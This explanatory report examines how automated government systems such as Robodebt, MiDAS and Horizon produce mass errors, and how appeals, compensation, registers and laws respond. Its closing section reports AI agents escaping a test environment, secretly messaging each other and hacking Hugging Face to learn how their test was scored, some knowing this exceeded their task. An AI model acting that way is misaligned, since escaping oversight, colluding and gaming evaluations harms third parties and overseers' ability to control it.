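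The same ambiguity affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Any sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Whatever the cause, combining models gains little when their errors are this correlated. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models reduces the typical error by about 7% if their errors correlate at 0.8, compared with 42% if their errors are independent.

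When five models misjudge a claimant, the harm to her is the same even if the reason is that her case was hard. But the reason matters to the agency because it affects whether adding another model would help. A second model may catch a flaw that only the first has, but if a record doesn't show when someone earned her money, no model can reliably determine the date from it.

### Linked data in the United States

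The clearest recent move towards shared data is in the United States, where the president ordered federal agencies in March 2025 to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. On 24 August 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) launched a National Fraud Detection Center. Its founding members include the FBI, the tax authority's criminal investigators, the Treasury and the inspectors general of a dozen agencies and departments, from agriculture to social security. Several states also contribute.

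Agencies have a good reason to link their records. Miller (2026), in *Statement on the Creation of the National Fraud Detection Center*, points out that fraud networks work across agencies while the government has fought them one programme at a time. A gang that spreads 500 stolen identities across ten programmes may look like 50 unremarkable claimants in each. Her organisation, the Program Integrity Alliance, supports the centre, but in June 2026 it also published an article, listed in its *Insights*, on how a federal sweep of hospices had exposed a long-standing problem with false positives.

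The centre produces leads for criminal investigations, and prosecutors need more than a database match to convict someone. That makes it safer than a system that stops payments automatically. The danger would grow if a benefits agency began suspending people's benefits because the centre was looking into them, since someone could then lose several kinds of support over one unproven suspicion.

A federal system called SAVE already shows how an error can spread. US immigration authorities set it up in the late 1980s to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, and the Department of Homeland Security now runs it. In 2025 the Trump administration connected it to Social Security records and made it easier for states to check voters in bulk. Those records can be out of date for people who became citizens after getting their Social Security number. States ran some 60 million voter queries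 between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the administration's figure reported in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026).

An examination of the system found that 22% of the people it flagged as possible noncitizens were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). The 22% is a share of flags, not of the 60 million queries, and a precision of 78% is better than most of the welfare checks described earlier achieved. But because states now share one system, a naturalised citizen who moves to another state can be falsely flagged there too, whereas an error in one state's records would often have stayed in that state before. ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reported that some state officials had complained of faulty results by July. In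 September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the overhauled system, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

### A few suppliers for many offices

Language models come from even fewer sources than fraud software, because only a handful of companies can afford to build the best ones. Many offices in US agencies have access to the same few major chatbots, but this access doesn't show how much their decisions depend on them. The same model can also behave differently in two offices if they give it different instructions and files.

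The blogger Prue argues in *AI in Government: Resilience in an Era of AI Monoculture* (2025) that governments should require variety when they buy AI. The essay also warns that contractors such as Palantir, which work for several agencies, make those agencies dependent on them and may spread the dominant models' influence by building the models into their products. The essay is an argument rather than a study, but it offers a useful precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Defense Department required that at least two factories be able to make its critical electronic components.

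The precedent applies better to breakdowns than to mistakes. If one company's model goes offline or triples in price, an agency with a second supplier can keep working, just as the Pentagon could turn to another factory. But the second factory was supposed to make an identical chip. If an agency's second model gives the same answers as its first, the agency can stay open, but it will wrongly refuse the same people.

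## Appeals and compensation when thousands are wronged at once

A right of appeal works well for occasional mistakes but much less well when software makes the same mistake about thousands of people, because each of them has to notice and prove it separately.

### Where people drop out

To get a wrong decision corrected, the person affected must receive the notice, work out that the decision is wrong, appeal before the deadline and produce evidence. A tribunal or a senior official must then reverse the decision. After that, someone at the agency has to repair the rule, or it will keep producing the same mistake.

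People drop out at every stage of the appeals process. In Michigan, many never saw the notice, and people who read their Robodebt notices had little chance of spotting the income averaging.

The losses multiply. Suppose an agency sends out 50,000 wrong notices. If 80% of the recipients read theirs in time, half of those realise it is wrong, a quarter of those decide to appeal, and half of those meet the deadline with the right documents, then:

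50,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2,500 appeals

If people appeal 2,500 of 50,000 wrong decisions, a rate of 5%, then 47,500 errors remain even if every appeal succeeds. Improving a single stage of the process helps only a little. If the agency made sure that everyone read the notice in time, appeals would rise to 3,125.

Appeal rates vary widely. Terry Carney calculates that 0.05% of Australia's unlawful Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. The rate is far higher in the scheme that compensates parents for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 24% of parents objected to the assessment of their case in the year to mid-2024 and 17% in the following year. Of the objections it decided, the recovery office upheld 21% in full and 16% in part.

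The two rates measure different things. A Dutch parent who objects asks the same office to reconsider, which is easier than going to a tribunal. These parents also had tens of thousands of euros at stake, a caseworker to explain the decision, and free legal help. Someone with a €300 debt and none of that help would probably be much less likely to object. But some of the parents who didn't object were satisfied with the result.

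Applicants to the Dutch scheme also didn't have to ask for a second look. Each got a quick first check and then, unless they declined it, a fuller assessment. According to the minister's answers to MPs in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the scheme recognised 14,805 parents at the fuller assessment after turning them down at the first check. That is about a third of all the parents it has recognised. If these parents had needed to object, and 18% had done so, fewer than 2,700 would have come forward.

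By contrast, objections had overturned the fuller assessment's refusal for only 92 parents. That assessment had probably left fewer mistakes to find, and thousands of objections were still undecided.

Another 5,286 applicants gave up after the first check turned them down. Based on the ministry's figures, about 43% of the refused applicants who carried on turned out to be victims. At that rate, more than 2,000 of those who gave up would also have been victims, although the true number is probably lower because people with weak claims had more reason to stop.

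### A ten-year queue

Persuading everyone to appeal would cause long delays. If all 50,000 people with a wrong notice appealed to a tribunal that can hear 5,000 cases a year, the last of them would wait ten years and the average person five, even if nobody else appealed in the meantime. If only 5% appealed, the tribunal would clear the 2,500 cases in six months, but only because the other 47,500 people did not appeal.

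A queue of this length has formed in the Netherlands. Parents whose losses went beyond the basic compensation, such as those who lost a home or a business, can claim additional damages. A committee used to assess each claim individually. In July 2026 Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister in charge of the scheme, told parliament that this method would have taken at least another ten to twenty years. In her letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), she reported more than 20,000 claims and expected 26,000.

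The government therefore steered parents in the committee's queue towards two faster routes. One is MijnHerstel, the ministry's online desk, where parents list their losses and can get an offer after a month. The other is SGH, a foundation that hears a parent's story and then proposes an amount, which takes about three months. Four out of five parents choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They may want someone to listen to them, or may not trust a ministry desk.

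By September 2026, parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claim, according to *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a parliamentary question by Moinat (2026). The foundation was closing about 300 claims a month but needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. In July it had about 7,250 claims, which alone would take two years to close at 300 a month.

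Court orders have not been able to speed up decisions. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the recovery office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and the office had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. It can owe the parent a penalty payment when it misses one. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen conceded that the system could not expand enough to help so many parents in time, and so had not complied with the law. A penalty can make an office handle one parent's case sooner, but if the office has no spare staff, another parent waits longer.

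### Why winning an appeal may not change the rule

A tribunal that hears one person's appeal normally decides only that case, so the agency can obey the order and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. Australia's Department of Human Services did this after losing about 29 Robodebt cases by May 2017.

If the debts in those cases were of average size, the agency lost about A$120,000 altogether, while a binding court ruling against averaging would eventually put A$1.76 billion at risk. An agency in this position saves money by not appealing when it loses, whether or not anyone plans it. It also decides which of these cases go further, because a claimant who has won has no reason to appeal.

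Claimants can't easily break this pattern. Someone whose debt has been cancelled may have nothing left to sue over, and the department hoped for that outcome when it reduced Masterton's debt to zero during a court case. The tribunal also didn't publish its first-level decisions, so a recipient preparing an appeal in 2017 could not look up how earlier appeals had ended.

Even a fair settlement can hide a repeated error. The Dutch recovery office had closed 11,200 objections by the end of 2025, almost half of them without a formal decision, often because it had reached a settlement with the parent. Settling gets the parent the money sooner but leaves other parents without a ruling to rely on. An office can partly make up for this by studying why objections succeed. The minister told MPs that when the office upheld an objection, the usual reason was a change to the compensation calculation or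 a benefit year that nobody had assessed. The office could check for both in the files of parents who never objected.

Settling early can also lead people to accept too little. The first Robodebt class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that this deal did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. Lawyers reopened the case and won another A$548.5 million, nearly five times as much. The difference suggests that the claims were worth far more with the government's internal documents, which people had not seen when they first settled.

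### What the three schemes paid

| Scheme | People covered | Average payment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, second settlement | About 125,000 | A$3,800 | Seven years from the end of the scheme to the planned payment |
| Michigan, *Bauserman* | About 3,200 | $6,250, before legal fees | More than eight years from the last automatic fraud finding |
| Dutch recovery operation | 43,753 parents | €40,400, before additional damages | Nearly seven years from the cabinet's resignation to the target date |

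The payments are hard to compare directly because the Australian money is in addition to the cancelled debts and refunds, and the Dutch average includes a high guaranteed minimum.

In Australia, the parties agreed the second settlement in 2025, and a judge approved it on 23 June 2026. It gives A$475 million to people who registered, whose number equals about 29% of the 433,000 people with averaged debts. Some of the others may not have qualified, but many probably missed out on a share because they had to register, much as people had missed out earlier because they had to appeal. The 2021 settlement was smaller per person. Split equally among the 381,000 people who had repaid money, it would have given each less than A$300.

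The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, although the package that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Most of that cost appears to be written-off debts that the government had no right to collect.

A welfare office may count compensation as income and cut the person's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the Australian government proposed exempting robodebt compensation from tax and income tests, and expected to pay it before the end of 2026. The bill had passed by 18 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The Netherlands has a similar arrangement with its own tax office but can't make one for other countries. Its scheme supports about 1,700 parents abroad, and some could lose local benefits because of their compensation, according to Palmen's letter.

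According to the State of Michigan's (2022) announcement of the settlement, the *Bauserman* case covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. The state's Supreme Court had set that limit in 2019 under the law that sets deadlines for claims against the state. The ruling excluded people who had lost money during the first 17 months of MiDAS, who had also had the least chance of knowing that a computer was at fault.

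Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people joined the settlement. That is 8% of the nearly 40,000 people whose fraud findings the state had reversed. Some of the others had never paid anything. Those excluded from the settlement could still get refunds, but not a share of the damages. Michael Pitt, the lawyer for those who joined, said all of them would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses".

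The Dutch state pays wronged parents 25% of the amount it wrongly took or withheld, plus €500 for every half-year their problems lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. If the benefits office reclaimed €11,000 from a family in 2013 and the recovery office assessed the case in 2023, the formula would give €2,750 plus €10,000. Adding the original €11,000 brings the total to €23,750, so the family would get the minimum. About 60% of recognised parents have received only the minimum. The half-years keep counting until the recovery office assesses the case, so its delays can increase what it owes.

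The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expects a total of €11.6 billion, or about €265,000 for each recognised parent. Only €1.7 billion of the spending so far was basic compensation. The operation also pays off debts, compensates children and former partners, and funds help from municipalities.

The cost of compensation could still rise. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government was likely to miss its 2027 target and that each extra year would cost about €200 million. According to the parliamentary question *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague published a ruling in late November that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. If other courts agree, many more children could claim.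 In NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, Palmen, one of the officials who warned early about the injustice, described parents who feel their lives have been on hold for years.

### Correcting everyone at once

Software that spreads a mistake can also make it easier to undo. If an agency has logged which rule it applied to whom, it can find everyone affected by a faulty rule and reverse all those decisions together. When a thousand clerks each make their own mistakes, nobody has a list of the people affected.

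Robodebt is the clearest example of relief that didn't depend on individual appeals. After the court declaration on Amato's debt, the government cancelled the income-averaged debts of more than 400,000 people without requiring them to win an appeal first.

Michigan did something similar more slowly. Its officials re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings and reversed most of them within two years of switching off the automatic process. In the *Bauserman* talks, a mediator then used detailed records to establish how many people the system had affected, how much the state had taken from them and how much it had already repaid.

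To correct errors on this scale, the agency needs a record of each decision that includes the data it used, the version of the rule it applied, the result and any money it took. It should keep these records for years, since the Australian and American victims waited seven or eight years for compensation.

Someone must also be obliged to look for other decisions with the same fault. In 2017, Human Services had the data to find every averaged debt but did not use it to do so. A law could require an agency that loses an appeal because of a fault in its system to search for these decisions and tell the people affected. Under such a law, the 29 early Robodebt defeats would have led to a search of the whole caseload more than two years before the scheme ended.

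An automated system may keep issuing notices while its lawfulness is in dispute. At the rate of 20,000 notices a week that Robodebt reached in 2016, eight weeks of legal argument would mean another 160,000 notices. A tribunal or ombudsman therefore needs the power to suspend a doubtful rule until the dispute is settled. If the rule turns out to be lawful, the state will have collected some debts late, which is usually a smaller harm than taking money from people who may not owe it.

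Cancelling every decision at once means forgiving some real debts. Suppose an agency has sent 60,000 notices for an average of €1,000, and 50,000 of them are wrong. If it cancels them all, it gives up €10 million that people owed. If it examines each case at a cost of €300, it spends €18 million, and at 5,000 cases a year the work takes 12 years. If the debts averaged €5,000, cancelling them all would give up €50 million, and it might make sense to check at least the largest.

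Records also can't settle every question. They may show that an office wrongly reclaimed €11,000, but not that the family lost its home as a result. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Part of the dispute concerns parents whom the recovery office had recognised because it could not prove that the tax authority had written to them before stopping their benefit. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, and said the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Officials would have to reassess every case to find out how many parents the scheme recognised for this reason. She has refused to do that because it would delay the operation and the government has promised that recognised parents will not have to repay the money.

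## Who answers for an automated error

Compensation comes out of public money, so a state can pay billions to people it wronged without any official or supplier losing money. Accountability also requires somebody to explain the error and accept judgment on it, which gets harder as agencies take on more systems. The Dutch tax office, for example, had identified 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people. A director who spent half a day a month on each would need 42 working days, more than any month has.

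### Where responsibility goes

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a policy, outsiders struggle to find anyone who clearly deserves the blame. Thompson still thought officials should answer for what they personally did and knew. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make the problem worse because several teams or companies write a program, people treat bugs as normal and blame the machine, and software firms own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

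Robodebt fits this account only partly, because an individual did do something wrong. The early legal warning got lost between departments partly because one official misled colleagues, as Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found. The number of people involved made that official's role hard to establish, and doing so took 11 years.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator often takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. An operator with little real control can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her idea fits Britain's Post Office scandal almost exactly, since the authorities prosecuted the people who used the software. It applies less well to welfare checks, where the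 first person accused is usually the claimant.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that once a computer makes the decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who turn the law into software. Michigan's MiDAS program supports their argument. Its designers decided that a claimant who ticked "I needed the money" had committed fraud intentionally. A caseworker with that opinion would have affected only her own cases, but the designers applied it to everyone who received the questionnaire.

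### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across Britain. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If there was less in the till, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Horizon got most transactions right, but its bugs sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. To open the next day, some subpostmasters signed accounts they knew did not balance, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

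The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without going through the police. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The Post Office's own prosecutions produced just over 700 convictions, and other authorities probably secured the rest. On these figures, convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Such a sudden rise was a good reason to check the software, although someone who trusted Horizon could believe it was exposing thefts that the old accounts had hidden.

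A change in the law made that check less likely. Section 69 of a 1984 Act had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its output as evidence. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule removed, and that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

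A defendant can in theory produce that evidence, but the records that might have revealed a bug belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a subpostmaster had little idea what to ask for. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, argues that the burden should move to the prosecution, because even an expert may struggle to explain how some algorithms work.

The case for the presumption is that computers now produce a great deal of ordinary evidence, such as phone and bank records. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials would take longer and some guilty people would be acquitted on a technicality. A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems by requiring proof only when a program's output is the main evidence that a crime happened. This was often true in the Horizon cases, because without the system's figures nobody would have thought any money was missing.

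A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the convictions collectively. The presumption remained in force. A proposed amendment, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have restored section 69. When the House of Lords debated the subject on 10 March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said a meeting had given him the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, complained in the same debate that the government had put its consultation in the "too hard to deal with" category.

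The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, did not discuss computer evidence ten days later, according to its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026), or at its 12 June 2026 meeting. In June it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law decides that. The presumption is also common law, so new rules probably could not abolish it, though they could perhaps make prosecutors disclose more.

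The same dispute has started again over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. Beamish told the Lords, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament, that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing it there. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting.

American courts are also undecided. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence and planned further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

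### What happened to those responsible

No one had faced a criminal charge over Horizon when the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) published its *Operation Olympos investigation update* (2026) in May. Detectives had interviewed 13 of the 53 people under investigation and held eight million documents. They hoped to send files to prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028, but said that without an increase from 111 investigators to 210, the work could take up to five years longer. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the investigation centres on perjury and perverting the course of justice. Fujitsu told MPs in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, which is weaker than a legal obligation.

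In Australia, the royal commission on Robodebt referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. Eleven months later the NACC declined to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest, according to Robertson's *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (2025). After hundreds of complaints, the NACC's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The NACC's investigation began in April 2025 and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

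NACC (2026), published on 11 March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled the colleagues drafting the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. Neither will be prosecuted. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence, and criminal courts cannot use key admissions the investigators obtained. An inquiry of this kind can therefore establish what happened but make punishment less likely.

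The other four were not corrupt, but corruption is a much narrower test than whether someone did their job properly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two who had run departments, had breached the ordinary code of conduct 97 times between them. The Commission could not penalise those who had already left the public service.

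Accountability for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was mostly political. The cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election, but the prime minister's party won and he led the next government. By resigning together, the ministers acknowledged that the state had done wrong, but those who had shaped the policy faced the same consequence as those who had nothing to do with it. Prosecutors decided in 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the finance minister, which moved money from one public account to another.

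In Michigan, people accused through MiDAS also sued the contractors that worked on it. That case ended in a small settlement, while the state paid $20 million in the separate class action. Individual officers can be easier to sue than companies or agencies. In Kentucky, for example, a judge refused a detective immunity in a case over a face match.

### Registers

Most of these consequences arrived years after the harm, so governments have also tried to make systems visible earlier. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries.

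The register is useful as an inventory. It lists each system's purpose, users, developer and stage of development. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, 21% use personal information, and Microsoft supplied 46 of them, more than any other vendor. An outsider can now see how far departments depend on one company, which used to take many separate requests for information.

The register is much less useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. A border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any tool listed, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags. Many entries for tools that classify or summarise documents do not mention the possibility of error. Few describe how the agency trains staff to recognise a mistake. About a quarter do not specify their data.

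Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear, although some of the others may have no AI to report. The best-known omission is Chinook, which immigration officers use to process visa applications in bulk. The immigration department says Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI. Lawyers have complained that it encourages hurried, generic refusals.

Das and colleagues conclude that registers risk creating an appearance of accountability. Their warning about the template is fair, but they studied what departments wrote rather than how the systems performed, so they cannot show that the unlisted safeguards are missing. A department could fix many of the gaps by adding fields for error rates, review procedures and appeals.

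### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an agency considers possible harm before it uses a system. Canada requires one for automated decision systems and uses a questionnaire score to assign each system to one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. But Das and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada had a publicly available government assessment, although some of the 303 probably did not need one.

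*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. Officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, so a low ranking should not prejudice them. Outside reviewers praised the simple decision-tree design but suggested trying more complex ones. The department kept the simple design because it wanted to be able to explain the results.

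These safeguards are better than those of most systems in earlier sections. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of its 65 questions about risk asked for a written explanation. The assessment gave little detail on what put an application into the slower group, and much of the supporting material, including the bias testing, is not public.

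The researchers compared it with what applicants wrote on Reddit. One post described a man who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours and C$1,500 to spend. The refusal letter said his assets were insufficient. Other applicants tried to work out how long they would wait, because with a delay they could lose a job offer or a parent could miss a birth.

This is weak evidence about the algorithm, because only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, unhappy applicants are more likely to post, and an officer wrote the refusal letter. But it does show that an assessment can describe the software accurately and still omit what matters to applicants, such as how long they have to wait if they are wrongly sorted.

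### Audits and reasons

An outside auditor can check a system after an agency has built it, without having to accept the agency's description. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. But nine is a tiny share of the algorithms the Dutch state uses. Auditors can make up for this limited coverage by choosing the systems that can stop payments or trigger investigations, and by picking a few others at random so that no agency can count on being left out.

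A duty to give reasons works one case at a time. The man with the layover received a reason he could not use, because it did not specify how much money would have been enough. A useful reason in a Robodebt notice would have been that the department had assumed the person earned the same amount every fortnight. Many recipients could have spotted that mistake immediately.

European law is moving in this direction. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer in Austria, whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

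### The EU's high-risk duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act combines several of these instruments. It classes AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Many systems used in policing, migration and the courts are also classed as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document it, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it.

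The agency using the system must assign trained people to oversee it, and must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and register the system in an EU database, although entries for policing and migration go into a section the public cannot see. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

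These duties were to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were late and that several countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Without a standard for measuring accuracy, a developer told to make a system suitably accurate might spend heavily and still fail. Opponents replied that people were already being harmed, and that a delay rewards agencies and companies that did not prepare.

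The argument about standards is convincing for the developer's technical duties but weak for the agency's, because a welfare office does not need an engineering standard to register a system, tell claimants about it or name the person overseeing it. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so some of the oldest ones had years left anyway.

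Even after the delay ends, the Act will most likely not cover purely rule-based programs like those behind Robodebt and Horizon, because it applies only to AI.

### Federal rules in the United States

For high-impact AI, the 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, requires US agencies to test systems before use, assess their impact, keep monitoring them, train operators and give affected people a way to seek human review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't comply, but an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The memorandum is an instruction from one part of government to another, so it gives a person harmed by a system no obvious way to enforce it. Brookings found that most entries for high-impact systems in operation lacked some risk information, which suggests that agencies are not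 under much pressure to comply.

### What would keep pace

Accountability could keep pace with the number of systems if each new one had its own owner, measurements and limits. The first requirement is a named official who can explain the system and has the authority to switch it off. Canada and Britain partly meet this requirement. Canada's directive makes a senior official responsible for each automated decision system, and Britain's transparency records have a field for a senior responsible owner, though agencies usually enter a job title instead of a name.

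Governments publish error rates for only some automated systems. London's police report false alerts from live face matching, and the US publishes each state's payment error rate for food aid, though that rate covers the whole process and not just the software. No country appears to require publication of a false positive rate for every automated decision system.

An automatic suspension rule would stop a system when its error rate passed a preset limit. Suppose an agency rechecks 100 randomly chosen findings a month and must suspend the system if 20 or more are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 5% would almost never reach 20 by chance. MiDAS ran for nearly two years, and reviewers later reversed 85% of its automated findings. It would almost certainly have failed this check in its first month.

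The cost of rechecking depends on the number of systems, not the number of decisions. If each recheck took two hours, an agency with 84 systems would need about 110 full-time staff, which a national tax office could afford. They would have to look for independent evidence instead of reapplying the system's own rule.

No government appears to have adopted such a numerical limit for its automated decisions. The AI Act will require agencies to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, but leaves that judgment to them. The American food-aid penalty has a fixed threshold, but a state that crosses it pays money and can keep using its software.

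Vendor liability is the least developed of the four. Agencies can write penalties into their contracts, but those protect the agency, and the people it wrongly accuses usually have no contract with the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defects. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone who receives a false benefit debt will generally have no claim under it against the company that wrote the program.

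## Comparison with the risks of frontier models

Vendors of welfare software are seldom liable to the people it harms, while laws aimed at disasters that have not happened already require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report certain accidents to the authorities. Whether these priorities are right depends on how the two dangers compare and how much anyone can know about the danger from frontier models.

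### Frontier risk in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. It notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological or chemical weapon. AAP's press release on the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that an AI agent beat about 95% of the teams in a leading cybersecurity contest in 2025.

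The experts judged in February that existing systems could not yet escape human control for good, though they were getting better at working on their own. Five months later, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for several days. It was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and took part anyway.

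OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that breaking into Hugging Face also could not have raised the agents' scores, because the scoring never included the check they expected.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One week of Robodebt notices in late 2016 probably harmed more people. The incident is important because no human directed the attack, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

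It was not the only such incident. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesman says the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

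### The two risk profiles

| Dimension | Mediocre systems in administration | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Routine, often thousands of wrong findings in one programme | Dozens of known incidents in testing, no catastrophe so far |
| Severity | Usually lost money, sometimes jail, a lost home or a death | From minor damage to mass death |
| Correlation | High among cases under the same rule or data | High among copies of the same model |
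| Visibility | Low, because many victims and overseers never learn of the error | High for a catastrophe, low for its warning signs |
| Reversibility | Money mostly, lost years never | From repair within days to none |
| Who bears it | People who depend on the state, especially poor people | Potentially anyone, including people who never used AI |

An agency can measure how often its software is wrong by rechecking a random sample of its decisions. Nobody can measure the frequency of catastrophes caused by frontier models that way, and the absence of one so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 50% a year, there would be about a 6% chance of four years passing without one. Frontier models also change so quickly that a year without a catastrophe from older models is little evidence about the risk in the next year.

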